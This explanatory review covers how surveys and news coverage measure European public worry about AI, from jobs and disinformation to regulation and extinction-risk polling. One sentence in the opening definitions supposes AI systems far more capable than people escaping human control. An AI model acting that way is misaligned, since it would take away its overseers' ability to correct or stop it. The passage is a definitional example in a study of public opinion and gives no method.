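# Public opinion and media framing of AI risk in Europe: what survey and press studies have found

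## How AI risk, public opinion and press framing are defined and measured

Research on public opinion and media framing of AI risk examines what people fear from artificial intelligence (AI), how news outlets describe the dangers, and whether the coverage affects the fear. In Europe (the EU, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway), polling firms and statistical offices run surveys, communication scholars analyse newspaper text, and political scientists compare countries and run experiments. These groups share few definitions. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their review, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it borrows its theories from elsewhere and mostly lacks tested ways to measure the same attitude consistently across studies.

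### Kinds of risk

Societal harm is damage from AI to jobs, privacy, fairness, news, elections or relationships, short of mass death. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) gives the example of software that scans job applications and reproduces sexist bias. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes death or disruption on a very large scale, for instance if terrorists use an AI model to design a virus that kills millions. Extinction risk, the extreme case, is the chance that AI ends humanity, perhaps because systems far more capable than people escape human control.

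The boundaries between types of AI risk are not sharp. A survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts combined extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in one question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the wording of such questions is disputed.

Public surveys often don't distinguish between types of AI risk. Dreksler and colleagues used a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 2014 to 2023, most of which concern AI in general. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks respondents to place AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" to human society. A translator who has lost work to a chatbot and someone worried about human extinction might both choose six. Repeating such a question over the years can show whether worry is growing, but not which risks people are worried about.

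### Who answers, and by what route

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, typically because the pollster draws addresses at random from a postal register. An opt-in online panel is a pool of volunteers, many of whom joined through an advertisement and earn small rewards. The pollster draws on the pool with quotas for traits such as age, sex and education, or weights the answers afterwards, so that the sample resembles the population. Of the 112 studies in Dreksler and colleagues' database, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with quotas or weights, and 43% used online samples with no adjustment. The database holds only English-language questions and leans towards the United States, so the European shares may differ.

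Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares the cheaper opt-in method with probability panels. In summer 2021, Pew, a US polling organisation, asked six samples of about 5,000 US adults each the same questions and compared their answers with 28 figures from high-quality government sources. The probability panels missed by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8, or 11.2 among adults under 30. Pew attributes much of the opt-in error to "bogus respondents", who answer yes to nearly everything. AI polls cannot be checked this way because there is no official figure for how many people fear AI.

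AI polls often break their results down by age, and a sudden swing among young adults in an opt-in series needs a second source before anyone builds an argument on it. A British case about churchgoing shows why. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published opt-in polling by the firm YouGov in which the share of 18- to 34-year-olds in England and Wales who regularly went to church had more than tripled since 2018. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* compared this with the British Social Attitudes survey, which picks addresses at random and in which the share of young adults who were churchgoing Christians was 8% in 2018 and 6% in 2024. The Society withdrew its report in March 2026. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, YouGov had not applied some of its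 anti-fraud checks properly, and fraud distorts results most for hard-to-reach groups because they contain fewer genuine respondents. NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) reports that the next round of the random survey again found no rise.

Chatbots may make this worse, though so far the evidence is patchy. A study that the survey company Prolific funded found text that a human probably did not write in under 1% of some 4,800 responses from 12 firms, but in about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

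People's answers can also differ depending on how they are asked, such as by a telephone interviewer or through a web form. Pew Research Center calls this difference a "mode effect". People tend to give a live interviewer the more respectable answer. ICMA's *Social desirability bias and mode effect* reports that in a Pew experiment, satisfaction with family life was 18 points higher by telephone than on the web.

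In *Differences in response characteristics between telephone- and web-survey modes*, Kimova, Hagan and colleagues (2024) compared telephone and web surveys in the UK, France and Germany, with 8,151 respondents and 50 matching questions. The two groups answered with about equal care, differing little in how much information their open answers contained, how much they varied their ratings, or how often they said "don't know". But the researchers also mention some large differences in the two groups' attitudes. A survey series that switches from telephone to web can therefore show a change in opinion when none occurred.

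### Sampling error, and the larger effect of wording

Even a perfect random sample misses the true figure a little, because chance decides who is in it. If a share *p* of *n* respondents gives some answer, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, which means that if pollsters repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges they calculated would contain the true share. For 2,000 respondents who split evenly, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/2,000) = 0.022, or plus or minus 2.2 points. For a subgroup of 200, it is almost 7 points. A change between two polls of 2,000 has to exceed about 3 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

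In practice the margin is often wider than the simple formula gives. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a US poll of 1,122 people, reports a margin of 3.9 points, compared with 2.9 from the formula, probably because weighting makes estimates less stable. The formula also assumes random selection, so the margin reported for an opt-in panel leaves out what may be the biggest error, the difference between people who join panels and people who don't.

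Question wording can change poll results by much more than sampling error. *Questionnaire design* (2020), a copy of Pew's guidance, reports that in January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action to remove Saddam Hussein, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. The 25-point drop is more than ten times the sampling error of a 2,000-person poll.

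The answer options have a similar influence. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites two UK surveys from 2023. In one, by the Office for National Statistics, 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits, and 43% said the two were equal. In the other, from October, 48% said the risks outweighed the benefits and 38% said the opposite. That leaves only 14% for every other answer, so presumably few respondents were offered, or chose, a middle option. In both surveys, more people thought the risks were greater than thought the benefits were, but a journalist could report the share who did as almost half or just over a quarter, depending on the survey.

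Smaller choices in question design also affect the answers. People answer differently when asked about losing their job to automation within five years than within their lifetime. Only 11% of the questions in the database offered a "don't know" option, and leaving it out pushes people without an opinion to give one. Trade-off questions, which make people choose between two goods such as safety and faster development, measure priorities that a question like "are you concerned?" doesn't.

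### Frames and agendas

Journalists, like pollsters, have to choose how to word an issue. *Framing* (Entman, 1993), an often-cited paper in communication research, defines framing as selecting some parts of an issue and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. A single text need not do all four, and what it omits may matter as much as what it includes. Entman's example is the cold-war frame in US foreign news, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their atheistic aggression as the wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

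An experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, shows that such choices can change decisions. People chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the first programme was described as certain to "save" 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble. When the description said that 400 people would "die", which is the same outcome, 22% did. In a survey experiment, researchers assign such versions to people at random, so they can attribute differences in the answers to the text. They have no such control over what newspaper readers see. Entman also warns that a frame in a text does not necessarily influence its readers, who bring their own beliefs to it. A count of frames in the press is therefore not evidence about public worry.

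Suppose that a group of scientists publishes an open letter about AI, and two editors write the headline. A coder who applies Entman's four functions would fill in the form like this:

| | "AI could wipe out humanity, scientists warn in call for global treaty" | "Scientists fret about AI doom while employers use sexist hiring software" |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Extinction risk | Societal harm: discrimination in hiring |
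| Cause | AI itself | Employers |
| Moral judgement | The scientists are right to warn | The scientists have the wrong priorities |
| Remedy | A global treaty | None given |

Both headlines are negative about AI, so a study that recorded only tone would code them the same way and miss their disagreement. Entman makes a similar criticism of researchers who simply add up positive and negative messages.

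Agenda-setting theory holds that the more coverage an issue gets, the more important the public thinks it is. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested this idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, and coded the political news in nine outlets that served the town. The emphasis that prominent news items gave to the issues correlated at 0.967 with the emphasis voters gave them, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

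McCombs and Shaw wrote that the match they found between voters' concerns and press coverage did not prove agenda-setting. They had compared voters as a group with the press as a whole over a few weeks, and editors who follow their readers' concerns would produce the same match. They thought this less likely because none of the nine outlets came from Chapel Hill. McCombs later reported that the vast majority of such comparisons give correlations of 0.5 or more. Researchers then went beyond the ranking of issues to study the attributes that coverage stresses. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) observe in *Agenda-Setting Research* that this brought the theory closer to framing. Applied to AI, agenda-setting predicts that a surge of articles will lead the public to rank AI higher among its problems, while framing theory predicts that articles about extinction and articles about biased software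 will leave people worried about different things.

### How researchers code news text

Content analysis is the systematic coding of many texts, by trained people or by software, to count topics, frames, risks or sources. In manual coding, researchers define in a codebook what counts as, for example, a mention of extinction risk, and coders apply those definitions to each article. McCombs and Shaw sorted news items and voters' answers into 15 categories this way.

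Two coders classify the same articles separately to check that different people understand the categories in the same way. The percentage of articles on which they agree can overstate how consistent they are when a category is rare. If each coder ticked "extinction" for a random 5% of articles without reading them, they would still agree on about 90%, nearly always because neither had ticked it. Researchers therefore prefer measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers want at least 0.8.

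Software makes much larger samples possible. Nguyen and Hekman collected 3,098 articles on AI published between 2010 and 2021 in *The Guardian*, *The New York Times*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. Their program weighted each word by how typical it was of an article compared with the rest, then sorted articles with similar words into 14 clusters. The researchers named each cluster based on its top ten words. They used a separate dictionary to identify risks, in which, for example, "privacy" indicated surveillance and "racism" indicated biased data. Two people then coded 210 random articles by hand. Alpha was 0.82, and the coders agreed with the program's choice of frame in 90% of cases.

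That result shows respectable consistency, but some of the 14 clusters, such as "A.I. & Healthcare", are closer to subjects than to frames in Entman's sense, because the label doesn't indicate who is to blame or what should be done. A word list also can't easily distinguish an article about racist software from one about software that detects racism. A dictionary detects only the risks its makers included, and this one had four categories (surveillance, biased data, disinformation, and cybercrime or cyberwar), with none for catastrophe or extinction.

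### Events that later studies use as markers

Studies that follow coverage or opinion over time often compare the periods before and after one of these events:

- 30 November 2022: the US company OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent text on request.
- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes the "pause letter", which asks AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
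- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement in which prominent researchers and company heads rank the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- 1–2 November 2023: the British government hosts the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park.
- 2024: the EU adopts the AI Act, which enters into force on 1 August and applies in stages. The law sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, sets strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have separate duties, which are heavier for the most powerful models.
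- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris, where investment and adoption get more of the attention than they had at Bletchley.

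## Which harms from AI worry Europeans, according to large surveys

About two-thirds of people in the EU expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, and a similar share are very worried about fake content made with AI. When pollsters ask about privacy, children and personal relationships, large shares express concern about those too. The results can't be used to rank the harms, because each pollster shows people a different list. Many of the same people think AI is good for medicine and for their own work.

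### Who ran the surveys

The largest surveys are Eurobarometers, which the European Commission pays for and which cover all 27 EU countries. The polling firm Verian carried out one of them, *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), for the Commission's employment department. The Commission published it in February 2025, but the interviews date from spring 2024. A second Eurobarometer, part of the Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026), tracks opinion on the EU's digital targets for 2030.

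English, Posthofen and colleagues (2026) combined several of YouGov's own polls from 2025. Infra4NextGen, an EU-funded research project, used a panel that the European Social Survey recruited from its random samples. CESSDA (2026), a consortium of social science data archives, summarises the results. *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) is from IE University in Spain, and *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) is from the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to press for action on AI.

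| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | One question about harm | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, AI at work | 25 April to 22 May 2024 | 26,415 in 27 EU countries | Whether robots and AI will make more jobs disappear than they create | 66% agree |
| European Commission, Digital Decade | February to March 2026 | Residents of the 27 EU countries | Whether online manipulation threatens democratic processes | 87% agree |
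| English and colleagues (YouGov) | August, September and December 2025 | Almost 25,000 in 12 countries, nine of them European | Whether AI has had a positive or negative impact on "news and the media" | 42% to 57% negative in five European countries |
| CESSDA (Infra4NextGen) | Five waves, 2024 to 2025 | Panel members in 11 European countries | Whether AI puts their job at risk | About 40% say yes |
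| IE University | October 2025 | 3,010 in ten European countries | Whether AI will sooner "make your life easier at work" or "threaten your job and income" | 45% choose the threat |
| Seismic Foundation | June 2025 | About 10,000 in the US, UK, France, Germany and Poland | Concern about AI replacing human relationships | 60% concerned |

The Commission and the European Social Survey start from random samples, while YouGov and Netquest, IE University's supplier, use opt-in panels. IE University surveyed only about 300 people per country. Even with random selection, that would give a margin of error of nearly 6 points, so its figures for single countries are rough. Seismic's headline figures combine American and European answers, and the foundation has an interest in finding that the public is ready to act.

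### Jobs, and machines as managers

In the Eurobarometer on AI at work, 66% of respondents expected more jobs to disappear than to appear, and 66% agreed that robots and AI steal people's jobs. These shares had fallen since 2017 by 8 and 6 points respectively. Pessimism persisted in August 2025, when YouGov asked a similar question in nine countries, six of them European. *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that 45% to 66% of people in each country expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, while at most 14% expected the reverse.

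People are much less worried about their own jobs. In the same YouGov poll, 16% to 27% of workers were worried about what AI would do to their current job. Worry about future careers was a little higher, at 21% to 28% in the five continental countries and about a third in Britain.

The Infra4NextGen and IE University figures for personal risk, about 40% and 45%, come from different questions, so they don't contradict each other. IE University asked people to choose between an easier working life and a threat to their job and income. It offered no "neither" or "don't know" option, so anyone who expected no change still had to pick one. CESSDA describes the Infra4NextGen answers in one place as being about people's own jobs and in another as about jobs in their field. YouGov asked about worry, which is not the same as expecting a risk. A 63-year-old accountant, for example, can believe that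 AI threatens accountancy without worrying about it. The share of European workers who are anxious about their present job is probably closer to a quarter than to a half.

Losing work is only part of what people object to. The Eurobarometer went through a list of things that an employer might do with digital technologies, including AI:

- 67% took a positive view of using them to improve workers' safety.
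- 49% were positive about using them to allocate tasks and shifts, and 44% negative.
- 57% were negative about using them to select job applicants, and 57% about using them to assess performance.
- 63% were negative about using them to monitor workers.
- 78% were negative about using them to fire people automatically. Only 16% were positive, according to Euronews (2025).

Similarly, between 40% and 55% of the Infra4NextGen panel accepted AI for administrative support or training, but far fewer accepted it for hiring or monitoring. When asked about their own job, only one in four people would be comfortable letting AI handle the administrative side.

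IE University asked people to choose between a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes and a flawless AI boss, and 90% chose the human. If respondents accepted that the AI was flawless, concern about AI errors can't explain their choice, but they may not have believed that an AI could be.

In a European Commission survey, 74% of respondents wanted a ban on fully automated decisions, according to a Commission infographic, and 53% agreed that robots and AI can make accurate decisions at work. The Commission's press release, *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), described the second result as majority support for using the technology to make decisions at work, although the statement was only about whether it can make them accurately.

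### False information and the 87% figure

According to the European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026), the 2026 Eurobarometer item on threats to democracy concerned online manipulation, "such as disinformation, foreign interference, AI-generated content, deepfakes". The Brussels Times reported the results as the share of people who see AI as a danger to democracy, 87% across the EU and 90% in Belgium, although it had correctly described the broader topic just before giving the figures.

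Someone who worries about Russian trolls but has never thought about AI would agree with that statement, as would someone who thinks AI is harmless except when a foreign government uses it. The 87% therefore doesn't show how many Europeans blame AI, and no reanalysis of the item could show this, because respondents gave one answer to everything in the statement.

In August 2025, YouGov asked more directly whether AI had had a positive or negative impact on democracy in the respondent's country. English and colleagues report that the share who saw a negative impact ranged from 21% in Denmark and Spain to 41% in the United States. Between 6% (Britain) and 16% (Canada) saw a positive impact, and between 15% and 32% weren't sure. One would expect a lower figure than 87% here, since people can see a threat in something that hasn't yet done any harm. But most Europeans apparently don't think that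 AI has already damaged their democracy.

Europeans are harsher about AI's effect on news. In Britain 57% called its impact on news and the media negative, as did 51% in Germany, 47% in France, 43% in Denmark and 42% in Italy. IE University found that 60% of respondents would trust an informational video less if they knew it was made with AI, and 86% wanted apps, videos and adverts to disclose when a voice or image is artificial.

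People also worry about disinformation when AI is not the main subject. In the 2026 Eurobarometer, 53% said fake news and disinformation online had affected them personally, 8 points more than in 2024. The question was about online platforms, so this does not show that fear of AI is growing, although AI may have contributed to the increase.

### How the list changes the order

Which harm ranks first depends heavily on the other answers offered. The 2026 Eurobarometer included a question on what holds people back from using AI. Privacy came first, at 39%, followed by wrong information at 36% and ethical problems or misuse at 32%. Job losses ranked lower. This is unsurprising, since people who fear for their jobs may have good reason to learn to use AI, whereas concern about the privacy of medical records is a reason to avoid it.

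YouGov asked people about AI's impact on 17 areas of life, and job security got the most negative rating on average. Seismic asked about both relationships and unemployment, and found slightly more people concerned about relationships (60%) than unemployment (57%). The gap is small and the figures include Americans, so this is not enough to conclude that Europeans worry more about relationships than jobs. It does show that relationships are a serious worry when people are asked about them, but most surveys, including both Eurobarometers, did not include a question on the subject.

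Surveys also find concern about children's use of AI. Two-thirds of the parents in Seismic's survey (67%) would worry if their child had a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% would worry about a friendship. In IE University's survey, 77% of people would rather their child learned only from human teachers than with the help of AI. The European Commission's most quoted figure on children, the 92% who call their protection online a priority, is not about AI. Neither is much of its *Flash Eurobarometer* (2026), published in July, which found overwhelming concern about the risks that children face on social media.

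Some surveys find almost equal concern about every harm they list. Evangelical Focus' *7 in 10 Europeans ‘highly worried’ about disinformation and fake AI-created content* reports an autumn 2025 Eurobarometer in which 68% of those interviewed were very concerned about fake content made with AI. The share was also 68% for hate speech and for the protection of their data, and 67% for threats to freedom of expression. When people can tick "very concerned" for every item, many do, so the results show little about which harm they would deal with first.

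The options a survey offers limit which concerns can rank highly. In another Eurobarometer, 42% picked foreign manipulation and disinformation as a serious challenge for the EU, which put it second. Euronews' *Is EU democracy under pressure* (2026) quotes Pawel Zerka of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who warned against reading too much into this result. He said the question itself reveals a lot about what the people who wrote it regard as the challenge.

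Pollsters have also measured how much AI matters to people compared with other issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that Seismic's respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A year later, the polling firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the UK, France, Germany and Poland. According to GZERO Media (2026), just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Together, these results are weak evidence that concern about AI rose in between, because Public First also polled in countries such as India, Nigeria and Vietnam, and it asked about the years ahead, which favours a technology whose effects are still arriving.

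### Welcome in medicine, unwelcome in news

YouGov's list of 17 areas is the best evidence that Europeans' opinions of AI vary by area. Its net scores are the share who see a positive impact minus the share who see a negative one. Healthcare and medicine scored between +21 and +50 in every country, everyday tasks at work between +15 and +50, and everyday life between +17 and +52. News, national democracy, dating, peace and security, and the effect on older generations had negative net scores overall. In Germany, 61% thought AI had been good for medicine and 51% thought it had been bad for the news, so some Germans must have thought both.

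Views on job security were the most divided, from −56 in Britain to slightly positive scores in Italy and Spain.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found a similar pattern. People tend to support AI where it seems to assist human skill, as in medical diagnosis, and become more sceptical where it seems to replace judgement or threaten rights. Trust in the institution also matters, since someone who trusts their hospital may also trust its software. This pattern fits the workplace results, in which people are divided over scheduling software but strongly object to automatic dismissal. It also fits IE University's finding that 81% would not let an AI manage their personal finances, even though this is a practical, private use that otherwise resembles the ones people like.

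It fits the news less well. A reporter who uses AI to search court records is getting assistance, and a reader might well approve. People who hear "AI" and "news" together presumably think of fake videos from strangers instead, though none of the surveys included a question about what they had in mind. If so, they are judging who uses the technology and what for.

General questions about AI combine people's views of its different uses into one answer. In August 2025, between 33% and 40% of respondents in each of the nine countries YouGov surveyed felt neither positive nor negative about AI. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes another survey, in which 41% to 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers, and concludes that Europe has not decided. Some respondents are surely undecided,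 but a nurse who likes software that reads scans and hates deepfakes may choose "neither positive nor negative" because it is the closest answer available.

Some favourable figures also cover more than AI. Verian's *Artificial Intelligence: European opinion divided* (2025) reports that 62% believe AI benefits the economy. A European Commission factsheet shows that the question was about "the most recent digital technologies, including Artificial Intelligence", and interviewers had just defined digital technologies to include smartphones, laptops and video calls. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* distinguishes AI from digital technologies more broadly. A question on robots and AI in the workplace is a cleaner measure, and 62% viewed them positively and 32% negatively. In a separate Eurobarometer in autumn 2024, 55% expected AI to have a positive effect on people's way of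 life over the next 20 years, and 35% expected a negative one.

### What people want from regulation

In every survey that asked about rules for AI, most people wanted them. In the Eurobarometer on AI at work, 84% said that robots and AI need careful management. We can't learn much from that figure, because hardly anyone would oppose careful management. Trade-off questions are meant to be more informative, because each answer means giving something up.

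When the 2026 Eurobarometer asked respondents to choose between two statements, 80% chose the one saying AI development should be "carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if developers face some constraints. Only 15% chose the one saying it should go ahead "with as few restrictions as possible, even if this means some safety risks".

YouGov worded its choice differently, asking people whether to prioritise effective government regulation, "even if this slows down the development of AI", or free development, "even if this means that the industry is less regulated". In seven EU countries, between 55% and 73% chose regulation and between 11% and 20% chose free development. English and colleagues add Britain, where the split was 78% to 8%. Spaniards chose regulation by 73% to 16% even though they are among the Europeans most positive about AI, which suggests that people can want regulation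 without disliking the technology.

Both questions lean slightly towards regulation. The Eurobarometer set a moderate position, with "some constraints", against an extreme one, with as few restrictions as possible, so a person who wants light rules would find the first closer to their view. Respondents also had to weigh constraints on AI developers against safety risks to everybody. YouGov's question is fairer, since slower development could in principle hurt the respondent. But its wording, "effective" regulation, assumes that the rules would work, and many people may not regard slower AI as a loss.

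Neither pollster asked respondents what they would give up for regulation. Given how much people like AI in medicine, a harder question might be whether they would wait two extra years for an AI cancer test so that regulators could check it. Answers to the 2026 Eurobarometer's questions on digital independence give a hint of what might happen. The Brussels Times reports that 82% wanted the EU to rely less on technology from outside, but 58% would switch to a European provider at a slightly higher cost. In an IE University survey, only 40% would accept higher prices for phones, computers and cars in order to depend less on China. These are different subjects, and support for regulation might fall less, but it would be surprising if it stayed at 80% when people were asked to accept higher prices or delays.

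One YouGov question did mention a diplomatic downside to enforcing technology rules, and the results were mixed. Pollsters asked whether the EU or the UK should enforce its rules on big technology companies even at the risk of annoying Donald Trump, or ease off to improve relations. Respondents favoured enforcement by 75% to 9% in Britain and by 53% to 17% in France, but by only 43% to 29% in Romania. English and colleagues point out that Trump's unpopularity probably explains part of this, because some respondents may not mind annoying him.

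Asked to choose between more public spending on AI to stay competitive and a continued focus on priorities such as health and education, 71% of respondents to IE University's survey chose the second. This is consistent with a public that wants AI under control and is in no great hurry to have more of it, but it doesn't show that AI regulation would decide how anyone votes. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want stronger rules, concede that the public supports such rules but gives the issue low priority, and argue that in such cases elites and institutions settle policy.

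### Who worries more

Men are more favourable to AI than women almost everywhere, including in all nine countries in a survey described by Social Europe. In the Netherlands, 42% of men but 22% of women told YouGov that AI would be good for the economy, and the gap was 13 to 15 points in Italy, Britain and Poland. The gaps were smaller, at 7 to 14 points, for AI's effect on society as a whole. In IE University's survey, 38% of men and 21% of women supported spending public money on AI.

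Seismic's claim that women are "2.2 times more concerned" than men is harder to use because it pools Americans with Europeans and the press release doesn't give the percentage for each sex. The ratio would be the same for 11% against 5% as for 66% against 30%, though concern would be far more widespread in the second case. Social Europe suggests that women are more concerned because deepfakes and online harassment harm them most. That is plausible but untested here, and men also use AI more. In France, 32% of men use it weekly in their personal lives, compared with 21% of women.

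Young people are generally more optimistic about AI. In the Eurobarometer on the next 20 years, 67% of those aged 15 to 24 expected AI to have a positive effect on daily life, compared with 55% of all respondents. Among people aged 55 and over, 41% expected a negative effect. However, YouGov found that 23% to 38% of adults under 30 in the five continental countries were worried about AI's effect on their future careers, slightly more than among all workers. In Britain and the other English-speaking countries, the range was 40% to 49%.

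More educated people worry less about AI on some questions and more on others. People who left school by 15 were more likely than average to expect harm from AI (43% against 35%), and people with more schooling took a better view of AI at work. Yet in the Infra4NextGen panel, 47% of the highly educated thought that AI put their jobs at risk, one of the highest figures for any group. CESSDA suggests that this is because they know more about the technology. They may also be more exposed to it, since 34% of graduates in Britain use AI at work every week, compared with 13% of other people. Income and class are also linked to attitudes, as Trippenbach and colleagues found more concern among people on lower incomes, and in the Eurobarometer 72% of those who called themselves upper class were optimistic about AI.

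The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes a study of more than 11,000 adults in eight countries, including the UK and Hungary. Political scientist Florian Stoeckel and colleagues found that views on what chatbots like ChatGPT mean for job security split along very similar social lines in all eight.

The groups that use AI most also tend to like it most. In the EU, 64% of residents aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI in the previous three months, according to the open data portal, against 7% of those aged 65 to 74. This doesn't show that using AI makes people less worried, because people who already like it may be quicker to try it, and being young or working in an office could explain both. English and colleagues argue that non-users are informed people who have chosen to reject AI, because two-thirds of the French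 say they know a great deal or a fair amount about it while only about a quarter use it weekly. Those totals don't establish that the people who say they know about AI are the same people who don't use it. Researchers would have to question the same people before and after they started using AI to find out whether use changes attitudes.

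## What surveys find when they ask about catastrophe and extinction

In August 2025, YouGov asked people in nine Western countries to pick up to three threats from a list as "most likely to cause human extinction". English and colleagues report that 13% on average picked robots or AI, compared with 61% for nuclear war, 40% for climate change, 30% for a pandemic and 14% for bees dying out. Thirteen months later Public First, working for the news outlet Politico, asked people in six countries how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. In each country, between 55% and 65% thought the risk was at least "moderate".

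Most of the gap between the two polls comes from how the pollsters asked, so the 13% doesn't support English and colleagues' reading that people are unlikely to see AI as a threat to their existence. Nor do the two polls show that fear of extinction more than quadrupled in a year, as a journalist comparing them might write.

### The Politico and Public First poll

Public First surveyed more than 2,000 adults online in each of the UK, France, Germany, Spain, Canada and the United States between 13 and 15 September 2026, days after staff at the AI company Anthropic had publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. The stated margin of error is 2.2 points for each country. The firm had weighted a British poll a month earlier by age and gender, region and social grade (Walkden 2026, *New Polling for POLITICO*), and presumably did something similar in September.

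For France, Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* (2026) gives figures for most of the answers on the scale. The fourth row below is 100% minus the sum of the published figures.

| Risk that AI destroys humanity | Share of 2,094 French respondents |
|---|---|
| Almost certain to happen | 12.2% |
| Significant | 23.5% |
| Moderate | 26.6% |
| A lower risk, or no opinion | 31.4% |
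| No risk | 6.3% |

The top three rows add up to 62.3%. The British total was similar, at nearly two-thirds. The totals for Germany and Spain were clearly lower but still above half. On average across the six countries, 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and about 26% called the risk moderate. Depending on the country, 22% to 33% saw a very low risk or none.

About the same share of Americans as French people saw at least a moderate risk, but more Americans chose the most extreme answer. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of Americans chose "almost certainly", 20% a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

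The share of French respondents counted as worried is 62.3% if "moderate" answers are included and 35.7% if they are not.

Public First also asked whether the laboratory staff who warn that AI will kill us all believe it or are marketing their products. In all six countries, more people thought the staff were sincere than suspected marketing. In France, 49.2% thought they were sincere and 25.4% suspected marketing, rising to 34.2% among those aged 25 to 34. Respondents can think a researcher is sincere but wrong, so this question measures trust in the people giving the warnings more than belief in the danger.

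### How one person can give both answers

Two polls can classify the same person differently even if she hasn't changed her mind. Suppose a teacher in Lyon puts the chance of human extinction this century at 10% from nuclear war, 6% from climate change, 4% from a pandemic and 3% from AI. YouGov's poll allows three choices, so she picks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic, and YouGov counts her among the large majority who did not pick AI. When Public First asks her about AI alone, she answers "moderate" because she thinks a 3% chance of everybody dying is far too high to call low, and Politico counts her among the people who see a real risk.

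A respondent might think that some people would survive any war, heat or disease, and that only a hostile machine could hunt down the last of them, though he finds that far-fetched too. He could tick AI in YouGov's poll because it is the likeliest of several very unlikely causes of extinction, and still choose a very low risk in Public First's. YouGov's 13% are therefore not necessarily the most worried members of Public First's 60% or so, because some people could be in either group without being in the other.

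YouGov's question produces a ranking, which can stay the same even if people become more or less afraid. If everyone in the nine countries came to think every threat on the list was ten times as likely, the share picking AI would still be 13%. Public First asked people to rate only AI, so its figures can't show whether they fear AI more than an asteroid.

### How much of the gap comes from wording

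YouGov's British polls are the best check because the pollster and the country stay the same. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, with 29% very concerned and 45% somewhat concerned (figures are rounded). Another 20% were not very concerned or not at all concerned. Four months earlier, YouGov found that no more than 16% of people in any of the nine countries, including Britain, picked AI as a likely cause of extinction.

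That gap of about 60 points is wider than the one between YouGov's ranking and Public First's rating. It appeared within a few months in 2025, well before the warnings of September 2026, so the passage of time can't be the main explanation. The December question was easy to agree with. Respondents could be "concerned" without judging how likely the threat was, "could eventually" allows for any date, and a threat to humanity might be much milder than extinction.

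An older YouGov survey shows the same effect for a threat unrelated to computers. In early 2022, YouGov asked Britons to pick the most likely causes of human extinction and to say which ones the government should prepare for. Only 16% picked the bees dying out, but 72% wanted the government to prepare for it. For nuclear war, the shares were 43% and 79%. People may want a plan even for a threat they consider improbable, so the 72% did not necessarily see a moderate risk. Still, the ranking gave little indication of how many people took the loss of bees seriously, and in 2025 AI ranked almost level with it.

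The limit of three choices probably explains only part of this. After Russia invaded Ukraine, YouGov found that the share of Britons picking nuclear war had jumped from 43% to 61%, while the shares for other causes stayed about the same. If everyone had already been using all three choices, some other shares would have had to fall. Small falls spread over a long list would be hard to spot, but many respondents seem to have used fewer than three choices. Such people could have added AI in 2025 without dropping another cause and didn't, perhaps because YouGov had asked for the "most likely" causes and they named only those.

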